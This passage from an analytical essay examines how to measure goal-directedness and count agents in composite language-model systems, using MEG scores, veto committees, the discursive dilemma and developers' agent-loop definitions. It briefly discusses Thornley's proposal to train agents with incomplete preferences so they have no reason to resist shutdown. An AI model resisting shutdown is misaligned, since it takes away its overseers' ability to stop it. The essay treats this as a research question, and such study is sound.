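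Here $\Pi_U$ is the set of most-random policies for the utility function $U$, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess would predict it. If the logarithms are base 2, the result is in bits.

Suppose a worker chooses between two options and picks the one that serves its goal 90% of the time. The policy that predicts it best gives that option a probability of 0.9, so the score is

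$$0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.47 + 1 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

| How often the choice serves the goal | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

The score measures evidence, so a system that makes more choices can score higher because there is more to observe. Ten independent choices at 90% give about 5.3 bits, which favours the goal over random choice by roughly 40 to 1. A worker that picks the *wrong* option 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because it is just as unlikely to do so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a system a negative score instead.

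If we don't know the system's goal, we can try a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues compared this score with the score for the official goal on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell, though not steadily, from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest target squares, and the narrower goal of reaching only those squares explained that behaviour best.

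### Two parts and a hidden coin

Suppose two parts each output 0 or 1, with the goal of matching. Both have access to the same coin flips and use them to set their outputs, so they always match. The observer doesn't know about the coin.

Taken separately, each part outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Nothing predicts its output better than a random guess, so each part scores 0 bits. If we treat the pair as making one joint decision, there are four options: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A system that always matches, and is otherwise as random as possible, chooses 00 half the time and 11 half the time. This predicts the pair perfectly as far as the goal goes, while a random guess gives each option a probability of a quarter. The score is

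$$\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

A group can have a measurable goal even when none of its parts has one when scored alone. If the observer discovers the coin and adds it to the model, both outputs become fully predictable, and the two decisions score 1 bit each, or 2 in total.

A causal model should include anything that affects two of its variables, so leaving out the coin is a mistake. This mistake is easy to make with language models, because two workers might share a random seed, a cached file or a sentence in their instructions that the observer has never seen. Riedl's measure for number-guessing groups is meant to detect a similar pattern.

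A positive joint score doesn't prove that the pair is trying to match. Two lamps wired to one randomly flipped switch would also score 1 bit for matching.

### Accidents, short policies and invented goals

Kenton and colleagues raised this sort of objection to Orseau and colleagues' work. A test based only on what a system actually does may count their rock in the pipe as an agent.

MEG has the same weakness. Suppose a modeller treats the rock's size as a choice among 16 sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock is always that size, so it gets the highest possible score, 4 bits. If the pipe's width instead varies at random across the same 16 sizes, the rock blocks it one time in 16, no more often than any other fixed size would, and its score drops to 0. A plumber who measures the pipe and picks the right stopper would still score 4 bits. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG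 describes behaviour only in the situations the observer has sampled, and suggest that scoring a system across interventions may solve the problem. With that change, MEG would be close to a graded version of the adaptation test.

Kenton and colleagues also objected that when there are very few possible behaviours, a goal can't make the description shorter. For example, "go right" is as short as "get the cheese on the right". MEG avoids this problem because it can give a single binary choice up to 1 bit. But it compares the goal only with chance, not with a simple mechanical rule, so a working thermostat or a pair of wired lamps can get the maximum score. Orseau and colleagues' method handles the lamps better than MEG but the single choice worse, and I see no reason to expect one score to handle both.

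MacDermott and colleagues also criticize Kenton and colleagues' algorithm because it finds an agent in the mouse and cheese example only when the causal model has separate variables for mechanisms. MEG gives the same score with or without those variables.

A further objection to any attempt to infer goals from behaviour is that some utility function fits whatever a system does. The problem comes from utility functions tailored to the system's behaviour, such as "produce exactly the text that this model produced". With enough freedom in choosing the function, we can find one that gives any predictable system the highest score. A utility function that values every outcome equally does not cause this problem. Every policy does equally well by it, so it predicts only random choice and scores 0.

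MacDermott and colleagues reply that we can define the utility function only over the effects of the system's actions, or penalise complicated utility functions. Both replies seem reasonable, but the first requires someone to decide which effects to include. If the system pursues an effect that nobody thought to measure, the score will be misleadingly low. A low score for a worker therefore shows only that we have little evidence of a goal among the effects we checked.

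### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that choices like this are unavoidable. They start from a definition with four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice, and call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

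Whether the boundary of a person with a stick includes the stick depends on what the person is doing with it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables are in the causal model. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need a principle for excluding such goals. A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

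A measurement can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which would be a problem for anyone trying to count agents, but the right frame can depend on the question being asked. A passenger on a moving train, for example, has a speed of zero relative to the seat and perhaps 200 kilometres per hour relative to the ground. The first speed is relevant to whether the tea will spill and the second to when the train will arrive, and the speed in either frame is a matter of fact.

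In the coin example, too, the scores were 0, 1 and 2 bits because they measured different things: how predictable each part is alone, how predictable the pair is, and how predictable both are to someone who can see the coin. A safety team that wants to know whether it can monitor each worker separately and ignore the group should compare the separate scores with the joint one. A gap between them means it can't. An engineer deciding whether to replace one worker needs only that worker's score. Once they have stated their purposes, most of the frame is settled and the rest depends on evidence.

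The scores are still partly arbitrary. The rock scored 4 bits because the modeller distinguished 16 sizes. With 1,024 sizes, the same rock and pipe would have given a score of 10 bits. It's therefore safer to compare scores within one frame than to read much into a single score. If dividing the options more finely changes the number of agents we count, and our purpose gives us no reason to prefer either division, then our purpose doesn't determine the count.

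The comparison with trains also makes the theory seem a little more precise than it is. Physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined reference frames mathematically. They leave open how to choose between frames, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a good basis, which is close to Dennett's view.

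### Scores for language models

With real language models, the main difficulty is telling a lack of ability from a lack of effort. A model may fail to design a protein because it can't, or because it can but doesn't check its work. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these by conditioning on capability, treating a model as goal-directed to the extent that it uses the capabilities it has towards the goal it was given. Its four main tasks require a model to combine several capabilities. It tests models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and finds that most are not fully goal-directed.

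To illustrate such a score, suppose tests of a model's separate skills imply that it could succeed at 80% of design tasks if it used all of those skills. Random choices would succeed at 20%, and the model succeeds at 50%. It has achieved half of the possible improvement over random choice, 30 percentage points out of 60. A weaker model that could reach only 50%, and does, would be fully goal-directed on this scale with the same success rate.

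The result is from April 2025, so we can't infer from it how current models would do. It is still a good reason not to assume that a model pursues the goal in its instructions as well as it can.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability. It first gives an agent standard capability tests, then changes the agent's environment in controlled ways and adds further goals. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes that left the task equally difficult, such as mirroring the map, and to having to reach an instrumental goal on the way. It was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. An agent distracted by such cues may have a goal but pursue it unreliably, or it may partly be responding to anything that resembles a goal. Success rates on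 ordinary tasks would not distinguish these possibilities.

The same evaluation uses *probes*, simple programs trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. If a probe can recover the goal's location, the network represents that location, but it may not use the information to choose its actions. Probes are therefore better for explaining failures than for showing that the model has a goal. If a model fails even though a probe can recover the goal's location, the cause probably wasn't a lack of that information.

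*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways to evaluate agents, including the Functional Intentionality Test, which rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. A worker in System B might get 3 for volition, because it launches its own tool calls over several steps, but only 1 for temporal commitment if its subtask takes two or three steps. These separate scores are more informative than a single number, but the test doesn't help the evaluator decide whether to rate the worker or the group.

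Both language-model evaluations above test individual models or agents. The voting simulation in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* is closer to what we need for groups. A similar measurement on a composite of language models would also have to control for the ability to delegate clearly. System B might miss its goal because the orchestrator writes unclear subtasks, even if every worker uses its full ability on the subtask it receives.

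### A minimum requirement for nested systems

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, doubt that behaviour is enough to detect agency. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and systems that behave the same way may work very differently inside. The poker example is less of a problem for MEG, which scores the player's decisions by their expected results rather than their actual ones. The point about mechanisms is a stronger objection, because an agent that can't currently affect anything will score 0 on MEG whatever goes on inside it.

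Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes by how they process information:

- Class I systems respond to their current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have memory, but the way they combine past and present inputs never changes.
- Class III systems change how they process inputs as a result of their own earlier activity.

One proposal is that only Class III systems can be agents. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it can rule out agency but can't establish it.

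Under the hierarchy, a nested system belongs to the highest class of any process it contains. One adaptive part therefore puts the whole system in Class III, even if everything else is a fixed script. A spreadsheet connected to a system that learns would qualify. So the hierarchy is useful for ruling out goal-directedness in a part, but it doesn't show whether the goal of a composite with an adaptive part belongs to that part, to the whole or to neither.

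Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. However, their own classes seem to depend on a frame. A language model with fixed parameters that keeps notes for later tasks is in Class II if the notes count as memory, and in Class III if they count as part of how it processes inputs. The paper also puts on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are much the same thing, in Class II. The reason may be that some thermostats have to store whether they are currently heating, but then the class depends on a small detail of the design.

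### Scores for Systems A, B and C

In System A, the planner's choice of sequences should score well for binding. The predictor is harder to score correctly because an accurate structure is usually the most helpful one, so the hypothesis that the predictor's goal is binding will predict its output quite well. The same would be true if the planner's goal were a poison. To separate accuracy from helpfulness, we would need cases where they conflict. Suppose the planner wrongly rejects every design with a loose end, including some that would bind. For a design that would bind, a predictor with binding as its goal would leave the loose end out of its report. One with accuracy as its goal would include it, so its score for binding would fall while its score for accuracy stayed the same.

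In System B, the observer has to include the subtask in the utility function, because a worker told to find binding sites and a worker told to prevent clumping should act differently. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about any system that receives its goal as an instruction. They also prove that if a worker's decisions are linked to the final protein only through its report, the worker scores at least as high for some goal about the report as for any goal about the protein. A worker whose only goal is to write a good report and a worker whose goal concerns the protein would therefore both score high for a goal about the report. Telling them apart takes an intervention, like the unread report in the causal test.

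System B could also contain a hidden coin. Two workers might each search one of two sites on the target. Each worker's choice looks random, but they never choose the same site because both read a shared file that divides the work. Each scores 0 for its choice of site, and the pair scores 1 bit for covering both. An auditor who examined the workers one at a time would miss the division of labour.

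Suppose first that the members of System C always choose the design with the higher total score. Suppose also that, over many projects, this design is the better binder 70% of the time and the easier one to manufacture 70% of the time. If we count only which of the two designs is better on each measure, the pair's choices score 0.12 bits for binding, 0.12 bits for manufacture and 1 bit for the total.

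If the last member to propose a design makes the decision, and a coin toss determines who goes last, the scores are reversed. Each member always proposes its own favourite when it goes last, and so scores 1 bit for its own goal in those cases. The pair submits the better binder half the time and the more manufacturable design half the time, so no fixed preference between the two predicts its choices better than a random guess, and the joint score is 0. An observer who also knew the order of proposals could raise the joint score to 1 bit with a utility function that assigns a higher value to whichever design suits the last proposer, but that function only restates the rule for settling disagreements. If the order changed once a year instead of once a project, Orseau and colleagues' switching model might still favour treating the pair as one agent that wants proteins that bind in some years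 and proteins that a factory can make in others.

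## Conflicting preferences among parts

If no single utility function describes a system's choices, the reason may be that several agents with different preferences are making them together. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) makes this idea precise and gives the example of a two-member committee sharing a pizza. One member likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and each can veto any change. Neither objects to swapping plain cheese for one of the toppings, but one of them will veto any swap between pepperoni and mushroom, in either direction.

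The committee's preferences are *incomplete*, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. It isn't indifferent between the toppings, because an indifferent agent would accept a free swap in either direction. Cyclic preferences are more obviously a problem. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the option it started with. A three-member committee that decides by majority can have cyclic preferences, for example if its members rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. A committee whose members each have a veto can't, because every change it accepts is better for at least one member and worse for none.

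### Why the starting point matters

Suppose System C has three candidate designs, which score as follows out of 10 for binding and for ease of manufacture: X scores 8 and 3, Y scores 5 and 6, and Z scores 9 and 4. At any time the pair has a current design, and either member can veto a replacement. With $u_i$ for the score that member $i$ cares about, the pair moves from design $a$ to design $b$ only if

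$$u_i(b) \ge u_i(a) \quad \text{for both members, and} \quad u_i(b) > u_i(a) \quad \text{for at least one}$$

| Current design | With mutual vetoes | With an agreement to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|
| X (8 + 3 = 11) | Moves to Z | Moves to Z |
| Y (5 + 6 = 11) | Stays with Y | Moves to Z |
| Z (9 + 4 = 13) | Stays with Z | Stays with Z |

If either member can veto a change, the result depends on where the pair starts. They leave X, because Z is better for both members. They never leave Y, because both alternatives are harder to manufacture. If they agree in advance to maximise the total, they end up with Z wherever they start.

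We can't give the pair a utility function by treating each missing preference as a tie. Y would tie with both X and Z, so X and Z would tie with each other, but both members prefer Z to X. We can instead give higher numbers to the designs that the pair would move to, and place Y wherever it fits. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. It gets the move from X to Z right, but it has to rank Y above or below Z, and the pair doesn't act on either ranking.

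A single agent can also get stuck if every change of design carries a penalty. For example, an agent that values X at 0, Y at 1.5 and Z at 3, and loses 2 with any change, will move from X to Z and otherwise stay where it is, just like the pair. Adding a fourth design, W, with scores of 10 and 5, distinguishes the two. The pair would move from X to Z and from Z to W, but not from X to Y or from Y to W. The single agent would make the first two moves only if W were worth more than X by over twice the penalty. It would refuse the other two only if W were worth at most twice the penalty more than X, so no fixed penalty can reproduce the pair's choices.

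Wentworth claims that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences. It is 2 for X, Y and Z, and it is always finite if the number of options is finite. The order dimension counts only the members needed to reproduce the behaviour, which can differ from the number of agents in the system. If System C had a third agent that ranked designs exactly as the binding agent does, the order dimension would still be 2. It would also be 2 for a single program with the rule "accept a change only if neither score falls".

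The same idea covers systems whose preferences depend on their history. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders' wealth depends on their past trades, and wealthier traders have more influence on what the market as a whole holds. Two markets with the same prices today may therefore respond differently to the same offer. To model this, we count each distribution of wealth as a separate state. The market has no preference between those states, because traders don't spontaneously give their money to one another. In System C, the memory of past favours could have the same role as wealth. If the manufacturing agent gave way on the last project, the binding agent may now return the favour by allowing a move from X to Y that it would otherwise have vetoed.

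### An agreement that leaves both members better off

Four years later, Wentworth had changed his mind about whether such a committee uses its opportunities well. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that members with vetoes can usually do better by signing a contract, and that the contract turns them into a single utility maximiser.

For example, suppose that in System C half of all projects start with X and half with Y. On each project, the pair gets one chance to change the design, and the alternative offered is equally likely to be either of the other two. Before any project begins, the binding agent promises not to veto a move from X to Y. In return, the manufacturing agent promises not to veto a move from Y to Z.

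| | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that end with X | 25% | 0% |
| Projects that end with Y | 50% | 50% |
| Projects that end with Z | 25% | 50% |
| Average binding score | 6.75 | 7 |
| Average manufacturing score | 4.75 | 5 |

Each member sometimes has to accept a design it likes less. But both averages rise, because Z has replaced X and Y is as common as before. The pair now ranks Z first, Y second and X third. A single agent that weighted manufacture 1.5 times as heavily as binding would have the same ranking, with values of 15, 14 and 12.5.

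The exchange has to be balanced. If three quarters of the projects started with Y, the manufacturing agent would have to keep its promise three times as often as the binding agent, and its average would fall from 5.375 to 5. Wentworth and Lorell propose drawing lots when the agents sign. If the manufacturing agent has only a one-third chance of giving up its veto, its average rises from 5.375 to 5.5, and the binding agent's rises from 5.875 to 6.

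The general argument applies whenever a system prefers option B to option A and doesn't rank a third option C against either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. They argue that a suitably randomised contract can then replace some A outcomes with B outcomes and leave C as frequent as before. If the preferences are not strongly incomplete, we can sort the options into groups of equals and rank the groups, which gives a utility function. So a system that has used up all its opportunities for such contracts is a utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as an intuitive presentation and leave a rigorous version to others.

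Even a good contract can be hard to keep. Once a project has started with Y, keeping the contract can only lower the manufacturing agent's score, which will fall from 6 to 4 if Z is available. The members therefore have to agree to the contract before they know which option they will start with, and something has to enforce it.

If all three designs are always available, the pair already moves from X to Z without an agreement to maximise the total. Such an agreement would therefore change only the projects that start with Y, where the binding agent gains 4 and the manufacturing agent loses 2. The manufacturing agent would have no reason to sign without some compensation, such as a concession on another project.

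### Assumptions and replies

Wentworth and Lorell list several of their assumptions. The two members have to agree about which offers are likely. Otherwise, they may not find a contract that looks good to both, although they could also bet on their differing beliefs. The members also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless a designer or a training process chose their preferences beforehand. If they thought ahead while trading, they might value a design for what they could later exchange it for, and that value would change as the remaining time shrank.

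Readers of *Why Not Subagents?* raised other objections. Negotiating contracts takes resources, and traders with private information can't always reach a deal that would benefit both. Some choices are also irreversible. If the laboratory had already committed itself on every project that started with Y, the manufacturing agent would have nothing to offer in return for the binding agent's promise. Wentworth accepted that the argument might fail if the necessary trades have no chance of occurring.

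The most fundamental reply came from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who denies that avoiding waste requires complete preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot settles the choice. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. System C has a gap of this kind between Y and Z, because raising Z's binding score from 9 to 10 wouldn't make the pair switch from Y to Z.

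The standard argument against preference gaps is that they can leave an agent with a worse option than one it could have kept. An agent that prefers Z to X, but picks arbitrarily whenever it has no preference, might swap Z for Y and then Y for X. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It only needs to remember that it once had Z, and doesn't need to start preferring Y to X.

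A committee with vetoes has the opposite problem of missing improvements. If it has X and can reach a better option, Z, only through Y, it will refuse to trade X for Y. In a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post, Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule, which rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one. A two-member committee that followed this rule would accept Y if it knew that Z was coming. It might then stay with Y or go on to Z, but it wouldn't end up with X.

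Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that they can work with probabilities. If moving to Y gives only a 50% chance of an offer of Z, the expected values of moving are 7 for binding and 5 for manufacture, while those of staying with X are 8 and 3. Neither choice is better for both members, so neither is a mistake.

Thornley seems right that preferences can be incomplete without being wasteful, but planning further ahead leaves a pair less room for incompleteness. Suppose that a pair chooses Y (5 and 6) over Z (9 and 4) on one project, and on another chooses a design that scores 6 and 2 over one that scores 5 and 5. Each choice is defensible by itself, but together they total 11 and 8, while the opposite choices would have totaled 14 and 9. A pair that planned both projects together under the Caprice Rule would have to avoid this. In general,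 if scores add up across projects, the members can avoid such losses only by choosing as if they gave binding and manufacture the same relative weights throughout. A pair that plans everything together will therefore choose much as a single agent would, but if it cannot foresee each project, its preferences can stay incomplete without visible loss.

### Whether sub-agents merge

Sotala and rorygreig disagree about whether an AI's sub-agents would merge under enough training, and the argument about contracts partly supports both of them. It is a reason to expect conflicting goals to combine, but not to expect parts with different specialities to become a single part.

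Whether training removes a conflict depends on what it rewards. The two scores total 11.5 on average with the vetoes in the example above, and 12 with the contract. Training that rewards both members for the total will therefore favour policies like the contract, without any negotiation between the members. Groups trained on a collective reward, such as those of Zarov and colleagues, are pushed towards such policies in the same way.

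If training instead rewards each member for its own score, each does better by keeping its veto, whatever the other does. The manufacturing agent loses 0.5 on average by giving up its veto and gains 0.75 if the binding agent gives up its own. The binding agent loses 0.75 and gains 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better if both gave up their vetoes than if neither did. Agents that learn separately may well keep their vetoes. The members of System C can avoid this outcome, because they remember earlier projects and can refuse favours to a partner that broke its promise.

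Training also can't remove a conflict that never comes up during training. If no training project started with Y, the pair would always move to Z, and training wouldn't change what either member would do at Y. The two would seem to have merged until a project started with Y.

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes making AI safer by training agents with incomplete preferences. These agents would have no preference between being shut down earlier or later, so they would have no reason to resist. Wentworth and Lorell think their argument counts against such plans. Thornley thinks such an agent would be under no pressure to complete its preferences, since doing so wouldn't prevent any loss it could foresee. But he admits that it may have no reason to keep them incomplete either, because it doesn't now object to the choices it would make after completing them. Whether it completed them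 would then depend mostly on what its training happened to reward.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Members can also disagree about facts. Suppose a third agent joins System C, and the three vote on whether to synthesise a design. They all accept that they should synthesise it if and only if the protein binds and a factory can make it.

| | It binds | It can be made | Both, so synthesise it |
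|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma. It can affect any group whose decision depends on several connected questions, and List and Pettit give the examples of committees that make appointments or award prizes or contracts.

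Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, asks whether such a group should vote on the premises or on the conclusion. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it will synthesise the protein against the judgment of two of its three members. If it votes on the conclusion, it won't synthesise the protein. To be consistent, it must then deny either that the protein binds or that a factory can make it, although two of the three members accept each claim. So if the group takes a view on all three questions and stays consistent, it must hold at least one view that most of its members reject.

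*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004) compares the dilemma with well-known results about combining preferences and restates a theorem that List and Pettit had proved two years earlier. The theorem shows that no voting procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments if it also meets three modest conditions, which are roughly these: it accepts any consistent set of individual views, counts the members equally, and settles every question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these conditions, usually most easily the third. Voting only on the premises gives up the third condition, because the group's answer about synthesis then depends on what the members think about binding and manufacture.

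In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) with Philip Pettit, applies these results to AI. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. Firms, courts and states can qualify. Workers on strike don't automatically form a group agent, even though they act together. List treats being predictable as an agent only as good evidence of being one, whereas Dennett thinks that is all there is to being an agent.

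List concludes from the impossibility results that a group's views can depend entirely on its members' views without matching them question by question. In extreme cases, no member shares the group's view. For instance, if the three agents also had to judge whether the protein was safe, and each rejected a different one of the three premises, every premise would pass by two votes to one. The group would then synthesise a protein that every member thought it shouldn't. List also argues that disagreement among the members doesn't count against a group agent, as long as we need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

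List acknowledges that he has no similar theorem about AI systems and the people who design them. He thinks he doesn't need one, because designers influence a system but aren't parts of it. The members of System C are parts of it, and their actions determine what the pair decides. A composite AI is therefore closer to a committee than to List's own AI examples, and the theorem applies to it directly.

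The theorem shows that a consistent group can't simply copy its members' views, but consistency alone doesn't make the group an agent. A spreadsheet that counts the votes on each premise and prints "synthesise" if both pass will also be consistent on this question. Better evidence of agency would be a group that noticed a contradiction between its decisions, on a question no rule covered, and revised one of them.

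### One confused agent or two clear ones

Inconsistent choices may come from a single confused agent. A language model that tends to pick whichever design appears first in its prompt will often keep the current design when it is listed first, so it may look like a deadlocked committee. We can check by offering a change that is worse on both scores, such as replacing Z with X, and listing X first. A committee with vetoes will always refuse, but the model will often accept.

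This check doesn't identify a single agent whose preferences have gaps but aren't confused. A person who cares about both career and family may turn down a job abroad, and would have turned down a job at home if they had started abroad. We could describe this person as a committee of two, and Wentworth suspects that human minds work somewhat like that. But the choices alone can't show whether there are two parts, because a single rule that protects both values would produce the same choices. We would have to find out whether separate parts adapt to protect each value.

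Agreement is also poor evidence that there is only one agent. Two agents with different goals will agree about every pair of designs until they consider a design like Y, which is better for one agent and worse for the other. As we saw earlier, agents that want the same thing can still fail to coordinate. A useful test therefore has to include options on which the supposed members would disagree, and be repeated with more than one of those options as the starting point.

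### Who can overrule whom in Systems A, B and C

In System A, only the planner makes decisions. A low confidence score from the predictor gives the planner a reason to change the design, but the planner can ignore it. By this criterion, the parts therefore don't conflict, and System A is one agent. The criterion could overcount agents if the planner cared about both binding and manufacture but had never decided how to weigh them. The planner might then refuse to leave Y, just as System C does, despite being only one agent.

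The answer for System B depends on whether the orchestrator can overrule its workers. Suppose one worker checks whether a new design binds less well and another checks whether it clumps more. If the orchestrator weighs the two problems against each other, the workers' disagreement is just information for a single decision-maker. If the software instead rejects any change that either worker objects to, System B will get stuck like a committee whose members have vetoes. Its preferences will be incomplete even if both workers are fixed checks without goals, so incompleteness wouldn't show that the workers are agents.

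System C with mutual vetoes is the clearest case of two agents, because we already know that each member pursues its own score and that the pair's choices depend on where it starts. If the members have an agreement and keep it, an observer can predict the pair's choices by treating it as one agent. The best test of the agreement is a project that starts with Y and offers Z, where the manufacturing agent would do better by breaking its promise. If it keeps the promise only because it expects a favour in return, it should stop keeping it once it learns that this is the pair's last project.

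## How agents are counted in language-model systems

Developers count the agents in a system by counting the places where a language model runs in a loop. They don't usually ask what any part of the system prefers. This method gives a definite number, but two systems that behave in the same way can have different counts if they are programmed differently.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only continues a text. Developers make an agent out of it by adding a program that runs the model in a loop. Each time, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, decides what to do next, and writes a request for a tool, such as a search engine or a structure predictor. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the model to read. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the loop reaches a limit on steps or cost.

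Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\alpha_t$ is the action the model picks, and $o_t$ is what the environment $E$ returns. The symbol $\oplus$ means that the program appends the action and its result to the history. In System A, the history starts with only the task. The planner sends a sequence to the predictor, which returns a shape. Both are in the history when the planner chooses its second sequence.

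The loop needs very little code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents, relying on a circulated snapshot for Anthropic's Claude Code. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and a single tool, which runs commands. Its results on a common software-repair test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although the results are self-reported and come from different models.

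Suppose that the tool is another loop. The orchestrator in System B writes "Find the places on the target where a protein could attach", and the program starts a new history for the worker, containing that sentence. The worker might search the literature nine times and run the predictor four times before it reports. The orchestrator's history grows by one entry, which contains its request and the report. In the equations, $E$ just takes longer to return $o_t$. The format doesn't show whether the report came from a worker, a fixed script or a person.

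Barbaste and colleagues found that other programs can call some coding agents as if they were ordinary models. OpenHands can hand its work to Claude Code or to competing agents from OpenAI and Google. Coding agents also differ in how much they delegate. Aider never starts a helper agent, while Claude Code's helpers can start helpers of their own.

### What the definitions count

Some common definitions of an agent don't help with counting. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* quotes the definition used by LangChain, a maker of agent software: an agent is a system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. By this definition, an application with thirty models could count as one agent or as thirty.

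Kim and colleagues count a system as one agent if it has one "reasoning locus", meaning a single sequential loop controlled by one model instance, even if the system uses tools or self-criticism. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly describes a single agent as having all control and planning within one decision-making unit, and gives the example of a travel assistant that books trips through other companies' software.

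Microsoft's *Differentiate agentic AI from multi-agent AI architectures*, a page of training material, also counts agents by their loops. A multi-agent system needs at least two agents, each with its own role, context, identity and loop, that together complete work none of them handles from start to finish. A program that always extracts, summarises and classifies a document in that order contains no agents, because the programmer fixed the order. A planner and a critic that take turns until the work is good enough are two agents. If one model gives itself different instructions partway through, Microsoft calls the case "debatable" but recommends treating it as one agent.

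Microsoft also suggests testing whether the system would still work if one agent did everything. If it would, the extra agents are a stylistic choice. Good reasons to use several agents include speed, since three parallel agents might finish in 10 seconds what takes one agent 30, and rules that forbid the same agent from both recommending and approving something. Most of these reasons have nothing to do with goals. A bank might run two copies of one program with different passwords so that neither can both propose and approve a payment. Under Microsoft's test, they would count as two agents even if both only followed instructions. The test also works poorly for the planner and critic, because one model that alternates between the two roles can often do the same work.

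IBM's *What is a multi-agent system?* defines such systems by how the agents relate to each other. When one agent calls another as a tool, the second is part of the first one's environment and cooperates only by supplying information. In a multi-agent system, the agents model each other's goals, memory and plans. System B is therefore multi-agent by Microsoft's definition, but usually a single agent with tools by IBM's.

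IBM's criterion is more relevant to goals, but a part can model someone else's goals without having any of its own. For example, a program that predicts what a customer wants to buy may still be a tool. Applied strictly, the criterion would also exclude many existing systems. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (2025), a position paper, argues that many language-model systems use the vocabulary of older multi-agent research but lack the autonomy, social interaction and structured environments which that research studied.

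Two technical standards distinguish tools from agents by their interfaces. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a model call tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents pass tasks to one another. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills, and it can report that a task is in progress, ask for more information, or reject the task. It doesn't have to reveal its memory or its own tools.

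The two standards suit different kinds of exchange, but a developer can offer the same program through either. A program offered as a tool may run a language model for an hour, and since a 2025 revision the Model Context Protocol has allowed tools to ask the user for missing information. The choice of standard is evidence of how the developer expects others to use the program, but it is little evidence of what the program pursues.

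### Summarisation agents and summarisation tools

*What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?* (Goldberg, 2024) describes a system that teaches people about a topic. It calls a retrieval agent to fetch documents, a relevance agent to filter them and a summarisation agent to write the summary. The same system could be described as one agent with retrieval, filtering and summarisation tools. Its behaviour would be the same, so the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg regards the two descriptions as "notational variants". If the summariser produces three drafts and merges them, that adds an ensemble, a standard way to improve accuracy, but no further agents.

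Goldberg rejects each of the usual reasons for calling a system multi-agent. One agent can have several prompts, areas of expertise and sets of tools. It can run two searches in parallel, and it can call a cheap model for easy steps and an expensive one for hard steps.

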